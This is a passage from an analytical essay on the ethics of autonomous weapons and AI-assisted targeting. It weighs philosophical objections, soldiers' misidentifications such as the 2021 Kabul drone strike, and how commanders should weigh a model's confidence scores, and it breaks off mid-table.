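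The example of the man who enlists out of hatred also supports the argument for autonomous weapons. In *Autonomous Weapons Systems and the Moral Equality of Combatants* (2020), Skerker, Purves and Jenkins concede that a machine that can't act for the right reasons can't act for the wrong ones either. Garry Young concludes in *Should Autonomous Weapons Need a Reason to Kill* (2022) that such a machine is morally preferable to ordinary troops, who will probably act for the right reasons but may not.

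Whether Young is right depends on how bad it is to kill for the wrong reasons. Suppose 90 of 100 soldiers kill for good reasons and 10 kill from hatred, while a machine would kill for no reason in all 100 cases. If a killing scores 1 when done for a good reason, 0 when done for no reason and −w when done from hatred, the soldiers total 90 − 10w and the machine totals 0. The soldiers therefore do worse than the machine only if w is greater than 9.

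Heller argues in *The Concept of "the Human" in the Critique of Autonomous Weapons* that an autonomous weapon only carries out its targeting rule and doesn't decide anything. The people who chose the rule decided to kill whoever fits it, and unlike the weapon, they have beliefs and reasons.

In 2018 the ICRC raised a narrower version of the objection. Someone who activates an autonomous weapon doesn't know which target it will attack, where or when, so arguably the user's intention doesn't extend to each attack. Heller replies that the same is true of the Mark 46 torpedo, in service since the early 1960s, which seeks out any submarine within range. It is also true of barrage fire, in which gunners fill an area with shells without aiming at anyone in particular.

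The comparison becomes stronger as the formula becomes more accurate. The officer launches the torpedo because enemy submarines threaten the fleet, and that reason applies to every enemy submarine it might find. A commander whose formula never errs can likewise say that everyone it selects is a fighter. If it sometimes selected farmers, she would have no such reason for killing them. The argument is therefore weakest against the flawless machine it was meant for, unless one insists that the machine is the killer, not the commander.

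An operator who follows every output can meet the first premise too. He believes the man is a fighter because the formula classifies him as one, much as a gunner relies on a spotter's report. If he presses the button only to fill a quota, he kills for a bad reason, but he could do that without a formula. Purves and his colleagues again allow that a large benefit, such as cutting civilian deaths in a war from 10,000 to 1,000, might outweigh the objection.

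### A right that soldiers give up only to other people

Skerker and colleagues try to repair the argument by asking what a killer is capable of, whatever his motives happen to be. Their version runs as follows:

1. Soldiers give up their right not to be attacked by enemy soldiers, which is why a soldier who fights by the rules doesn't wrong the enemies he kills.
2. People can give up such a right only to someone capable of having duties, which requires understanding moral reasons and the value of a human life.
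3. A machine understands neither.
4. Soldiers can't pass their permission to kill on to something that couldn't have received it directly.

They compare this permission to the one a client gives her accountant, who may read her financial papers but may not send them to another firm. By the same reasoning, an officer who sends out an autonomous weapon wrongs even the enemy soldiers it correctly identifies.

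Soldiers who act from hatred are no longer a problem for the argument, because it requires only that a soldier be able to act for moral reasons. Missiles are not a problem either, since a missile officer on a submarine chooses the target and can understand what he is doing. A critic could object that a weapon is either a simple tool, whose user does the targeting, or so sophisticated that it must have moral understanding. Skerker and colleagues answer that a machine might obey the rules better than soldiers do merely because it misidentifies fewer objects and reacts faster.

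That is plausible, but it doesn't show that a machine applying an officer's criteria does the targeting. The Mark 46 torpedo also finds the submarine it attacks. The agreement also leaves out many of the people a force would most want a formula to find. It covers soldiers of reasonably just states, and insurgents if they wear uniforms, carry their weapons openly and obey the law of war. An insurgent dressed as a farmer isn't clearly a party to it.

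The argument also has an odd consequence. An operator who approves every output without thinking has the capacity that Skerker and colleagues require, even if he never uses it. His approval would therefore make an otherwise wrongful killing permissible, although he had added nothing to the decision.

### People as data points

Other critics are concerned with how the process treats the victim. Heyns (2013) told the United Nations in *Report of the Special Rapporteur on extrajudicial, summary or arbitrary executions* that most legal and moral codes assume that humans make the decision to take life. He warned that "taking humans out of the loop also risks taking humanity out of the loop". In a later chapter, which Heller quotes, he argued that a machine can't do justice to the gravity of such a decision even if it is more accurate than a person. The Campaign to Stop Killer Robots, a coalition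 that wants a treaty on these weapons, objects to "reducing us to data points".

The argument can be set out like this:

1. Respecting people's dignity requires whoever decides to kill them to recognise them as human beings.
2. A formula processes measurements and recognises nobody.
3. Letting it decide to kill people therefore violates their dignity, even if they are lawful targets.

Heller thinks the first premise would condemn much of modern war. The crew of a B-52 bomber at 25,000 feet knows nothing about the individuals below. Artillery crews use radar to trace enemy shells back to the gun that fired them, then shell whoever is near it. Britain's Brimstone missile searches for the radar signature of a tank. No one considers these victims individually, and they usually couldn't tell whether a human or a machine had chosen them.

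MacIntosh also doubts that people would rather be killed by a human than by a machine. Ozlem Ulgen, one of the critics he discusses, cites evidence that people in Yemen feared drones, but human pilots controlled those drones. MacIntosh suggests that a human killer might even make death worse, because the victim would know that the killer could take pity on him but wouldn't.

The fact that armies have long used a weapon doesn't prove that using it respects the victims. Armies laid anti-personnel mines for decades before most states agreed to ban them. The campaign group Article 36 objects to mines and autonomous robots for the same reason. In a 2012 statement, it described both as "killing by machine", because both respond to a signal with force.

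Critics who say that a formula fails to respect the person targeted have a harder time explaining artillery. A gun crew shelling a trench gives each man in it less individual scrutiny than he would get from a formula that checks whether he is surrendering. Jenkins and Purves argue that using a weapon that is much better at telling lawful from unlawful targets could be more respectful of people than using ordinary weapons.

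In *Robots and Respect* (2016), the philosopher Robert Sparrow accepts that the case for autonomous targeting in some restricted settings is stronger than critics usually admit. But he thinks a just killing requires a relationship in which the attacker acknowledges what makes the target liable to attack, and that a robot can't have such a relationship. He concedes that the relationship might instead be between the officer who launches the robot and the people the officer intends to kill, in which case the robot is in much the same position as an artillery shell.

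Renic and Schwarz argue in *Crimes of Dispassion* (2023) that the violation lies in the process, not the effect. An autonomous drone and a piloted one may fire the same missile and leave the same burnt body, but only the pilot could have weighed the victim's moral worth. They also object that an autonomous weapon can't take in everything that makes a person liable to attack. A correct formula would answer that objection, but not their claim that a right answer isn't enough unless someone has understood it. Heller says that nobody can refute such a claim, only accept or reject its premises.

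Keeping the decision with humans to protect fighters' dignity may lead to more civilian deaths. Suppose human crews would kill 980 fighters and 20 civilians in 1,000 attacks, while the formula would select 1,000 fighters. Protecting the fighters' dignity would then mean 20 more civilian deaths. Sparrow agrees that fewer civilian deaths would make a strong case for using the weapons.

People can be reduced to data even without an autonomous weapon. Renic and Schwarz quote an intelligence source on the American drone programme, in which people made every decision. He said analysts stopped using the names of the people they were following, and each person became "just a 'selector'". The same objection applies to an operator who sees the man on the road only as a score of 0.97. But relying on a few features can't be enough for the objection to apply, because a soldier who fires at a distant uniform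 does that too. If the officer keeps in mind that she is about to kill a human being, she meets the first premise even when nearly everything she knows about him came from the formula.

### The freedom not to shoot

The law of war permits attacks on lawful targets but doesn't generally require them. A program that goes straight from "this attack is lawful" to "attack" therefore leaves out a decision. The argument for keeping a person there has four steps:

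1. Sometimes it is better to spare someone whom the law allows a soldier to kill.
2. Nobody can list all these occasions in advance.
3. Whoever makes the final decision must therefore be free to refrain for a reason that no rule mentions.
4. A formula refrains only when its rules or training lead it to.

In *Just and Unjust Wars* (1977), the political philosopher Michael Walzer collected examples from memoirs of soldiers who were unwilling to shoot an enemy. During the Spanish Civil War, George Orwell saw an enemy soldier running along the top of a trench, holding up his trousers with both hands. He didn't shoot, partly because a man in that state looked too much like a fellow human being. In the First World War, Robert Graves looked through his telescopic sight and saw a German taking a bath. He disliked the idea of shooting a naked man, so he handed the rifle to his sergeant, who shot the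 German.

Walzer accepts that both men were lawful targets. The soldiers had a right to shoot and no duty to hold back, but they could choose not to shoot. Skerker and colleagues give a peacetime parallel: a landlord may be entitled to evict a tenant who has stopped paying rent, but still decide to wait because the tenant is seriously ill.

A programmer could code some of this restraint. If Graves's whole unit had followed a rule against shooting naked people, the German would have lived, because the sergeant would have followed it too. Coded restraint can be more dependable than mercy, which varies from soldier to soldier. A system that learned from many cases in which soldiers held their fire might even respond to situations nobody had listed.

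A formula with exceptions for sparing lawful targets would still miss some cases. Few programmers would think to include a man holding up his trousers, and fighters who discovered an exception for men who are bathing or holding up their trousers could use it to cross open ground. A program could instead spare one lawful target in 20 at random. This would save lives, but it would not be mercy, because the choice would have nothing to do with the person spared.

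Heller argues that compassion is irrelevant to obeying the law of war, and that anger and stress do more harm in combat than compassion does good. The first point doesn't answer Walzer, because the soldiers he describes held their fire when the law allowed them to shoot. The second does answer him if soldiers must have either full discretion or none. But a force could use the formula only to forbid attacks, never to order them, and leave soldiers free to hold their fire. If the formula were correct, this would prevent angry soldiers from making unlawful attacks and still let compassionate soldiers decline lawful ones.

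The law professors Eliav Lieblich and Eyal Benvenisti argued in 2016 that armed forces have a legal duty to exercise discretion. They compare an armed force to a government agency, which has power over individuals and so must consider each case instead of binding itself completely in advance. In a passage that Heller quotes, they say that people settle a machine's "inner deliberation" beforehand, so it exercises no true discretion. They don't object to remote killing as such, since that objection would also rule out drones and cruise missiles.

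The analogy is a better fit for an army that controls a town than for two armies fighting each other. No treaty states a general duty to reconsider each attack on an enemy combatant, so the moral argument is stronger than the legal one.

Of these objections, the argument from discretion applies most clearly to a human who follows a score, because an operator ordered to approve every "attack" is no freer to refrain than the drone is. But if the formula's output is "permitted" instead of "attack", and someone with real authority to refuse then decides, the argument doesn't apply, because that person still has the discretion not to attack.

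### Cold violence

Defenders of autonomous weapons often point to soldiers who kill from rage or hatred. Renic and Schwarz reply that much of the worst violence in history was orderly and unemotional. They worry about systems in which classifying and eliminating people efficiently becomes the main purpose. They don't equate autonomous weapons with genocide, and they accept that every army needs systems, including the rules of war.

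One of their examples is the American war in Vietnam. Under Defence Secretary Robert McNamara, a former car executive, the military measured progress by counting enemy dead. Soldiers treated people in conical hats or loose black clothes as potential enemies, and an American medic recalled that the count gave them an incentive to kill.

To explain how such systems weaken restraint, Renic and Schwarz draw on the psychologist Herbert Kelman, who studied mass violence and identified three processes:

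- **Authorisation.** People feel less responsible when an authority approves the violence. Renic and Schwarz think a computer can have this effect, because operators trust its apparent neutrality and rarely understand its calculations.
- **Routinisation.** Dividing a killing into small technical tasks leaves few moments when anyone has to ask whether it is right.
- **Dehumanisation.** The victims come to seem less than human, while those who kill them lose the habit of making their own judgments.

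If the formula were correct, following it would not kill anyone unlawfully, however numb its operators became. But people would still choose where and how often to use it, and have to keep it correct as the war changed. If routine made them care less, they might relax its threshold or widen its definition of a fighter. Renic and Schwarz cite Barack Obama, who said that the machinery of the drone programme had become too easy to use and that he had to impose reforms.

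This is a prediction about institutions, and the historical cases are limited evidence for it. People made the decisions in Vietnam and in the drone programme, and political pressure may explain more than the counting and the databases do. Still, the prediction applies to human operators as much as to autonomous weapons. A force could test it, for example by checking whether officers reject fewer recommendations the longer they use a system.

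*On the Pitfalls of Technophilic Reason*, the 2025 commentary on Heller by the same two scholars, objects that a machine takes over a role that used to rest on human judgment, whether or not it decides as humans do. It argues that Heller's torpedoes and mines are a poor comparison because the weapons that worry critics would use AI to identify targets by much broader criteria. It adds that a soldier who fires into an area without knowing who is there still understands what it means to kill.

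Heller could say the same of a commander who activates an autonomous weapon. The commentary's point is stronger if she activates it once and it attacks many people over several days than if she sends it against one trench for ten minutes, because in the first case her understanding has to cover deaths she never considered separately.

The two scholars also resist the idea of a flawless machine. They call the belief that autonomous weapons will one day behave better than soldiers "an article of faith", and want people to judge a weapon by what it actually does. That is good advice for a defence ministry, but it doesn't settle whether accuracy would be enough. That question is one of principle, and Heller's critics themselves say that no improvement in accuracy would satisfy them.

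In their example of current practice, a human approves each target. They cite a 2024 Bloomberg report that a Project Maven operator could approve as many as 80 targets in an hour, or one every 45 seconds. Such an operator may have good reasons, the capacity for moral thought and a formal right to refuse, but is unlikely to notice in 45 seconds that the man at a marked position is holding up his trousers.

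## Human and machine errors compared

People who defend algorithmic targeting on grounds of accuracy only have to show that software would mistake civilians for fighters less often than soldiers do, and soldiers make many such mistakes.

### Misidentification in Afghanistan

An attack on a real military target may also hit civilians nearby, or soldiers may aim at civilians they mistake for the enemy. CNA (2018), an American research organisation that studies military operations, found that such misidentification led to about half of the civilian casualties that US forces caused in Afghanistan. CNA based this finding on past incidents, but its report doesn't give the number of incidents or explain how analysts classified those with several causes.

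In one of its examples, from Kunar province on 15 May 2011, soldiers at an observation post saw four people who seemed to be digging and moving rocks on a nearby ridge. Insurgents had attacked the soldiers every day for a week. None of the four wore a headscarf, so the soldiers assumed they were men, and one seemed to have a weapon slung across the back. The commander approved an attack in self-defence, which killed one girl and wounded four other people, all aged 6 to 17. They had been cutting grass with metal sickles and carrying it in their headscarves.

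In February 2010, an American sniper shot a man who had climbed out of a ditch after a firefight, holding what looked like a weapon. Afghan police officers with the snipers realised he was a local farmer.

Nine days later, in Uruzgan province, a drone crew watched a group of vehicles for about three and a half hours. The crew believed the vehicles were carrying insurgents to attack American troops, even though they had driven away from those troops and were now 12 kilometres from them. Video analysts told the crew that they had seen children, but this information never reached the ground troops who had to decide whether to attack. Helicopters then attacked the vehicles, causing 23 civilian casualties.

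A better classifier might have helped in Kunar, where soldiers mistook a sickle for a weapon, but it would have made less difference in Uruzgan, where people had already spotted the children.

CNA's figure of one half is the share of civilian deaths caused by misidentification, not the share of attacks in which soldiers misidentified the target. Suppose misidentification caused 50 of 100 civilian deaths, with one death per mistake. The soldiers could have been wrong in 50 of 200 attacks (25%) or in 50 of 20,000 (0.25%). Comparing their error rate with a program's requires knowing the total number of attacks.

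### Why soldiers misjudge what they see

Heller draws on decades of psychological research, some of it about expectations, to explain such mistakes. In one series of experiments, police officers briefly saw Black and white men holding either guns or household objects, and had to decide quickly whether to shoot. They wrongly chose to shoot Black men more often. They were equally good at telling guns from other objects in both groups, but prejudice had lowered t in the threshold rule, so they needed less certainty before shooting a Black man.

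In one experiment, American military cadets mistook tools for guns more often after seeing pictures of Middle Eastern men in traditional clothes. Students holding a gun were more likely than students holding a ball to think that other people were holding guns. Operators of the Patriot air-defence system judged aircraft differently depending on whether misleading information arrived early or late.

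Other studies concern the body and the surroundings:

- **Sleep.** Performance on a task that involved memory and decisions fell by 25% for each day without sleep. Among severely sleep-deprived Norwegian cadets, 59% were willing to obey an order to shoot at people whom nobody could positively identify as combatants.
- **Mental fatigue.** After 49 minutes of demanding mental work, soldiers in one study were 16% more likely to shoot at the wrong target.
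- **Stress.** Army Rangers and Navy SEALs in simulated combat showed greater mental impairment than alcohol intoxication produces. Anxious police officers in another study made almost twice as many wrong decisions about whether to shoot, and shot nearly one in five surrendering suspects.
- **Aim.** In a US Army simulation with 2,000 soldiers, a quarter failed to reach the lowest qualifying standard, which is 23 hits out of 40.

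Noise, heat and time pressure add to these problems. Soldiers also work in close-knit groups under strong leaders, which makes it harder for anyone to question a shared belief.

Most of this evidence comes from laboratories and exercises. Real danger may make people's judgment worse, but soldiers outside a laboratory can sometimes wait, move or ask a colleague. Some results don't favour machines. In the Norwegian study, which measured obedience as well as tiredness, 41% of the exhausted cadets were unwilling to shoot. A program given the same order would fire every time unless its developers had written a rule against it.

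Heller doubts that training can do much. Warning people about their biases has little reliable effect, and experienced naval officers in an air-defence simulation showed the same biases as trainees. Changing the situation in which people decide is more promising, at least for the effects of emotion, but he thinks armies can't choose the situations that soldiers face in combat.

CNA's account of Afghanistan suggests that better procedures can prevent some of soldiers' errors. From 2009, the international force under General Stanley McChrystal began putting snipers in position before operations so that troops would need artillery and bombs less often. It also studied normal daily life in an area so that troops would be less likely to find it suspicious. Civilian casualties fell over time without apparent harm to the mission, though other changes in the war may have contributed. These measures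 reduced the number of decisions soldiers had to make under pressure, without requiring them to think differently. A future program would therefore have to outperform soldiers working under improved procedures, which is harder than outperforming the soldiers in Kunar.

### Eight hours over Kabul

On 26 August 2021, during the American evacuation from Kabul airport, ISIS-K, the Afghan branch of the Islamic State group, killed 13 American service members and more than 100 civilians. The strike cell, the team responsible for preventing another attack, then received more than 60 pieces of intelligence about imminent threats in 36 hours. According to a briefing by General Kenneth McKenzie published by U.S. Central Command (2021), one recurring report was that ISIS-K would use a white Toyota Corolla.

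At 8:52 a.m. on 29 August, Zemari Ahmadi, an aid worker, drove a white Corolla to a compound that the military had linked to ISIS-K. Drones followed him for about eight hours while he gave people lifts, stopped at offices and loaded the boot. Just Security gives innocent explanations for the car, the bag and the containers.

| What the cameras showed | How the military read it | More likely explanation |
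|---|---|---|
| A white Corolla at the suspect compound | The attackers' car | A very common car |
| Someone handing over a bag | Similar to the computer bag used in the airport attack | A laptop bag from Ahmadi's boss |
| Men loading containers into the boot | Explosives | Water for a home with an unreliable supply |
| A man approaching the parked car | A fellow conspirator | A civilian |
| A large fireball after the strike | Explosives in the car | A propane tank behind the car |

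At 4:51 p.m., Ahmadi backed into a courtyard about three kilometres from the airport. Two minutes later, a missile killed him, two other men and seven children.

McKenzie said the strike cell had reached "reasonable certainty", the standard American forces use for positive identification. He insisted it had not rushed, but also said it had no time to study the normal pattern of life. Eight hours of video of one man do not show how many innocent people in Kabul do the same things every day.

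Lieutenant General Sami Said, the inspector general of the Air Force, reviewed the strike and found no violation of the law. In Roll Call's *Pentagon investigator finds no crime in Kabul drone strike* (2021), he called the strike "an aggregate process breakdown" that involved many people. He told Air & Space Forces Magazine and other media that the intelligence had probably been sound, but that the team had wrongly connected it to this house and this car.

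Said attributed part of the mistake to confirmation bias, in which the team took what it saw as support for what it already believed. His review recommended a "red team", someone in the strike cell whose job is to challenge its conclusions. Activity that seems to confirm a suspicion "could also be very benign", he said in Air Force Times' *Watchdog finds no misconduct in mistaken Afghan airstrike*. Just Security was not satisfied with this explanation and found it hard to understand how anyone could take a common car, a bag and some water containers as definite confirmation of a threat.

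To illustrate how this can happen with invented numbers, suppose there was a 1 in 20 chance, or odds of 1 to 19, that this was the attackers' car when the drones began to follow it. The driver then does five things that an aid worker is just as likely to do as a bomber, so the odds should stay at 1 to 19. But an analyst who thinks a bomber is three times as likely to do each of them multiplies the odds by three five times. That raises the odds to 243 to 19, and the probability from 5% to about 93%.

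A program with good data on how often people in Kabul drive white Corollas and carry water would not have made this mistake, but the military lacked such data. If the analysts had given the program their own estimates, it would have reached 93% too.

Software might have been more useful just before the launch. CBS News reported that video recorded two minutes earlier shows a child in the compound, whom nobody noticed at the time. Finding a person in a video is a much narrower task than working out whether a driver is a terrorist. A program that could only delay the strike might have given the team a reason to look again.

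### What a fair comparison would measure

Evidence that people make mistakes doesn't show that machines would make fewer. Trabucco and Heller, in *Beyond the Ban*, argue that machines might eventually do better than soldiers in some situations, but observe that nobody has systematically compared the two. They propose breaking each legal rule into separate mental tasks, measuring how well soldiers and machines perform them, and estimating how much each could improve.

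One of their scenarios closely resembles the Kunar attack. Women are cutting grass with sickles in an area where the enemy has attacked before. To spare them, a soldier or a machine must recognise that they are wearing ordinary clothes, that they have no fighters' insignia, that they are cutting grass and not building a defensive position, and that they are holding sickles and not rifles. If a system performs each task correctly 95% of the time, and its errors are independent, it gets all four right only about 81% of the time. A test of weapon recognition alone would therefore overstate the system's reliability.

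None of the image-classifier tests by Hekler, Lehmann and their colleagues in 2025 and 2026 involved telling fighters from civilians, so they don't answer this question.

A fair test would give soldiers and software the same footage, intelligence and time. Comparing frightened police officers with a program that sorts clear daylight photographs would be misleading. The test should also cover everyone involved in an attack and how they share information. CNA describes a study of Afghanistan in which the rate of civilian casualty incidents was ten times as high for drones as for manned aircraft, even though the drones had good cameras and precise weapons. This was partly because the chain of command was complicated and information didn't reach the people who needed it. Testing the cameras alone would not have revealed these problems, though the finding applies only to that period and setting.

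A program that never attacks kills no civilians, but it misses every fighter, and some of those fighters may go on to kill people. A comparison of soldiers and programs should therefore count both kinds of error. In an invented example, soldiers and a program each assess the same 1,000 people, 100 of whom are fighters.

| | Fighters attacked | Fighters missed | Civilians attacked |
|---|---|---|---|
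| Soldiers | 80 | 20 | 27 |
| Program with a strict threshold | 60 | 40 | 9 |
| Same program with a lower threshold | 80 | 20 | 36 |

With the strict threshold, the program attacks a third as many civilians as the soldiers do, but it also finds fewer fighters. With a threshold low enough to find as many fighters as the soldiers do, it attacks more civilians than they do. The soldiers in this example are therefore better at telling fighters from civilians. A comparison that counted only civilian deaths at the strict threshold would not have shown this.

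A more accurate system can still kill more civilians if a force uses it more often. If soldiers carry out 100 attacks and 10% are mistakes, they make 10 mistakes. If software allows the force to carry out 1,000 attacks and 5% are mistakes, the force makes 50 mistakes.

A defender of the software could reply that it also finds 950 fighters, while the soldiers find 90. To find 950 at their own error rate, the soldiers would need about 1,056 attacks and would make about 106 mistakes. This reply holds if the force would have carried out those attacks anyway, but not if the software is the reason for the larger campaign. Lavender, for instance, reportedly marked 37,000 people, whereas analysts used to compile files on a few dozen commanders. The error rate may also rise above 5% as a force goes further down such a list.

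The number of people killed by each mistake matters too. The Kabul strike, a single mistake, killed ten people. Heller expects small autonomous weapons to be very precise. If 50 mistakes with such weapons killed one person each, 50 people would die, half as many as if soldiers made ten mistakes like the Kabul strike.

Heller thinks the most persuasive objection to autonomous weapons is that they reduce casualties and so make it easier for democratic states to go to war. He adds that the same is true of most weapons developed over the past century.

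Undiscovered mistakes can distort soldiers' records as well as software's. According to military documents obtained by *The New York Times* and quoted by Common Dreams, analysts concluded within three hours of the Kabul strike that it had killed at least three children. The Pentagon did not admit that the strike was a mistake until 17 September, almost three weeks later.

### Many copies of one model

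Mistakes by software can be more concentrated than mistakes by people. Suppose herders in one valley carry long staffs over their shoulders, and 100 patrols each meet one herder. If every soldier independently has a 5% chance of mistaking a staff for a rifle, about five herders will die. But 100 drones using the same model all apply the same learned parameters, so if one classifies a staff as a rifle, the others usually will too, although differences in light and angle may save some herders. The model could be wrong in only 5% of cases across the country and still misidentify almost everyone in that valley.

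A second copy of a model is also a poor check on the first. If two people are each wrong 10% of the time and their mistakes are independent, both will be wrong about the same case only 1% of the time. Two copies of a model with the same error rate will normally give the same answer when they analyse the same image, so both will still be wrong in about 10% of cases.

People's mistakes are rarely independent either. Investigators interviewed 22 people directly involved in the Kabul strike, none of whom had prevented it. The strike cell had been looking for a white Corolla since the morning. But people at least bring different knowledge to a decision. The Afghan police officers knew the farmer the sniper mistook for a fighter, and might have saved him if the sniper had asked them first. Red teams try to use such differences. Developers could try something similar by training several models on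 different data.

One update can correct a flaw in every copy, as with a mistake in hand-written code. But an enemy who finds the flaw first can exploit it in all of them.

### From open ground to streets

Ronald Arkin, who designed the ethical governor, believes that machines could eventually obey the law of war better than soldiers do. Trabucco and Heller list his reasons. A robot doesn't need to protect itself, so it can hold fire and gather more information even at the risk of being destroyed. Its sensors may be better than human eyes, and it can combine information from more sources faster. It feels no fear, anger or exhaustion, and it doesn't ignore evidence that contradicts its expectations. It could also report violations by the soldiers who work with it.

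The point about self-protection is strong when only the robot is in danger. A robot could have moved closer to the people on the ridge in Kunar to look at their sickles. But if it had been guarding the observation post, waiting would have put the soldiers at risk, and in Kabul the strike cell was trying to protect thousands of people at an airport. Arkin's claim about expectations also depends on how the program is designed. If it starts by assigning a high probability to a white Corolla carrying a bomb, it needs strong contrary evidence to clear the driver.

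Noel Sharkey, a roboticist who opposes autonomous weapons, thinks better sensors won't be enough. He argues that they may detect a person without showing whether that person is a fighter. He also argues that the law lacks a definition of a civilian that programmers can translate into code, and that computers may not be capable of common-sense reasoning about a battlefield. His last two objections are weaker against programs that learn from examples than against hand-written rules.

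Heller nevertheless predicts that it is "only a matter of time" before autonomous weapons comply with the law better than soldiers ever have. His evidence about human weaknesses makes this more plausible, but it cannot show when or in which settings this will happen. Trabucco and Heller are more cautious. They say nobody can yet tell conclusively whether soldiers or machines would do better with the truck or the women cutting grass, but research on human cognition suggests that machines might do better, at least eventually.

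The difficulty of targeting depends heavily on the setting. CNA expects it to be easier for autonomous weapons under water, in air defence and against targets such as missiles and armoured vehicles, because civilians are rare in these settings or easy to recognise. Serious errors have still occurred in air defence. In Iraq in 2003, a Patriot system classified an American Navy aircraft as a ballistic missile. After its operator switched it to a mode that allowed it to fire, the system launched automatically and killed the pilot.

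Targets are harder to identify in streets than in a desert because fighters and civilians may wear the same clothes, use the same cars and carry similar objects. They also hide one another from view and change what they are doing. Even if a program correctly identified 99 of every 100 tanks in a desert, that would be weak evidence that it could distinguish a man carrying a rifle to an ambush from one carrying a length of pipe home, because that distinction depends on the man's purpose and on local habits.

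CNA therefore recommends starting with simpler missions and studying the results before moving to harder ones. It also suggests that if autonomous weapons turned out to endanger civilians less than soldiers do, the duty to take feasible precautions might require armies to use them. That duty would apply only in settings like those where armies had made the comparison. A program that had proved safer than soldiers at attacking a trench in open country would need a separate test before anyone used it in a market town.

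## Weighing uncertain situational awareness against a confident output

Even if a program had passed such a test, a commander would usually have other sources too, including radio intercepts, reports from his troops and his own view of the ground. He would have to decide how much the program's output should change his mind, and all his sources could be wrong even if they agreed.

In *We Shot the Wrong People*, Ramos (2026) describes an incident in August 2009, when he led an American Ranger platoon in the mountains of Khost province, Afghanistan. Twenty hours into a twenty-seven-hour firefight, intercepted radio calls indicated that enemy fighters were tracking the patrol and closing in. Snipers with powerful scopes reported enemy movement, and a machine-gun team confirmed it. Ramos authorised his men to fire, and they fired on the wrong location. A gunshot wounded one Ranger, and a ricochet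 nearly blinded another.

Ramos concludes that AI should inform a decision to kill but not make it. He thinks software that combined sensor feeds and flagged contradictions might have changed the outcome that day. He also accepts that autonomous weapons may work at high altitude or on the open ocean, where there is little ambiguity. But on the ground, soldiers have to work out what people intend. A child crouching by a road could be playing, hiding, injured or planting a bomb, and Ramos doesn't believe that more data or computing power would let a machine judge which.

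His own case doesn't obviously support this, because the judgment that failed was human. Ramos had elite troops, air support and good communications, and he could do everything he says a computer can't. A defender of automation could cite the firefight as a reason to rely on people less, though it isn't evidence that software would have done better. A program that compared the intercepts with the two reports would have found no contradiction to flag, since they all supported the same conclusion. To prevent the mistake, it would have needed information that Ramos lacked, such as the exact position of every Ranger on the ridge.

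The case therefore supports the first half of his conclusion only if the software adds something new. The second half, that a machine should never make the decision, depends on his claim about reading people's intentions, and the firefight doesn't test that claim.

Tiredness may also have made the reports sound more certain than they should have. *Dissociable effects of fatigue on performance and metacognition from automatic target cuing*, a study of people searching for undersea threats, found that participants became more confident in their false alarms as they tired. An automatic aid that pointed out possible targets didn't help alert participants find more threats, but with it, their detection didn't get worse as they tired.

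### From seeing movement to knowing what it means

In the 1990s Mica Endsley, an engineer who later became chief scientist of the US Air Force, divided situational awareness into three levels:

1. **Perception:** noticing what is there.
2. **Comprehension:** understanding what it means.
3. **Projection:** predicting what will happen next.

An error at one level carries over to the next. Ramos's snipers may have correctly perceived movement but, at the second level, mistaken it for the enemy's. The prediction of an attack would then have been wrong as well.

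Most image classifiers help only with perception. In the earlier examples of the man on the country road, a program might give a probability of 0.9 that he is carrying a rifle. Suppose there is a 0.7 chance that a man with a rifle in this district is a fighter, and a 0.5 chance that such a fighter is on his way to attack the post. The chance that all three are true is 0.9 × 0.7 × 0.5, or about 0.32. The screen shows 0.9, and a tired officer could easily mistake that for the probability that the man is an armed fighter on his way to attack the post.

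### What three reports are worth

As in the Kabul example, odds make it easy to combine evidence. Each new report multiplies them by its likelihood ratio:

new odds = old odds × P(report | fighters) / P(report | not fighters)

Suppose a commander in a position like Ramos's starts with a 20% chance that the people on a ridge are enemy fighters. He receives an intercept, a sniper's report and a machine-gunner's report, and each is four times as likely if they are fighters. If the reports are independent, the odds rise like this:

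| Evidence so far | Odds | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1 to 4 | 20% |
| Intercept | 4 to 4 | 50% |
| Intercept and sniper | 16 to 4 | 80% |
| All three | 64 to 4 | 94% |

Now suppose the commander receives the same three messages, but the sniper has heard about the intercept and would call any movement on the ridge enemy movement, and the machine-gunner is repeating what he hears the sniper say over the radio. The second and third reports would then have come no matter who was on the ridge, so they multiply the odds by 1 and the probability stays at 50%.

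Real reports usually fall somewhere between the two. The correct factor for the sniper's report compares how likely that report is under each hypothesis, given that the intercept has already come in. If that factor is 2, and the machine-gunner's is 1.5 given both earlier messages, the odds are 12 to 4, a probability of 75%. A commander can't calculate this during a firefight, but he can ask the sniper what he sees without telling him what to expect.

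### What a confident output adds

A model's output multiplies the odds in the same way. Suppose that in tests a model flagged 90% of fighters and 10% of civilians. Its flag then multiplies the odds that a person is a fighter by 9, which raises the commander's estimate from 20% to 69%. At dusk, with smoke in the air, the same model might flag 80% of fighters and 40% of civilians. Its flag would then only double the odds, raising his estimate from 20% to 33%.

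The screen may show "90%" both times, because the score reflects the base rate and error rates of the tests. A commander who adopts that score as his own conclusion disregards his reasons for starting at 20%.

An extremely high score doesn't avoid the problem, because an occasional undetected fault limits how far any output can raise the probability that someone is a fighter. Suppose a model normally gives a score above 0.99 to 90% of fighters and to only one civilian in 1,000. Such a score multiplies the odds that someone is a fighter by 900, which raises a 20% probability to 99.6%. But suppose that in one case out of 20, an undetected fault makes the model give everyone a score above 0.99. About 90.5% of fighters and 5.1% of civilians would then get that score. The factor falls to about 18, and the probability to 82%.

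The weight also depends on what the commander already knows. Suppose he starts with odds of 1 to 4 and has counted an intercept worth a factor of 4. He then receives an output worth a factor of 9 from a model that used the same intercept and a drone image. If he multiplies by both factors, he gets odds of 36 to 4, or 90%. But the factor of 9 already includes the intercept, so the correct odds are 9 to 4, or 69%. To avoid counting the intercept twice, he has to know what evidence went into the model.

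His starting figure may be uncertain too. If he can only say that it lies between 5% and 40%, and that the output multiplies the odds by a factor between 2 and 9, the result could be anywhere from about 10% to 86%. The model's confidence doesn't narrow this range, because it doesn't measure how well he understands the situation.

It is sometimes easier to work backwards from the attack threshold. To raise the probability that someone is a fighter from 20% to a threshold of 90%, the evidence has to multiply the odds by 36. The commander can then ask whether this model, in conditions like these, has been at least 36 times as likely to flag a fighter as to flag a civilian. If nobody has checked its record in such conditions, he has no good reason to assume the ratio is that high.

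### How people respond to machine advice

In *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill*, Holbrook, Holman and colleagues (2024) tested whether people weigh machine advice sensibly in simulated decisions about force. They showed participants eight greyscale images for 0.65 seconds each, marked with symbols for enemies or for civilian allies. One image then reappeared without its symbol. Participants said which symbol it had carried, heard a robot's opinion, answered again, and decided whether to fire a missile. The researchers reminded them that mistakes could kill children. The robot described itself as fallible, and it agreed or disagreed with participants at random.

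| | Laboratory, 135 people | Online, 423 people |
|---|---|---|
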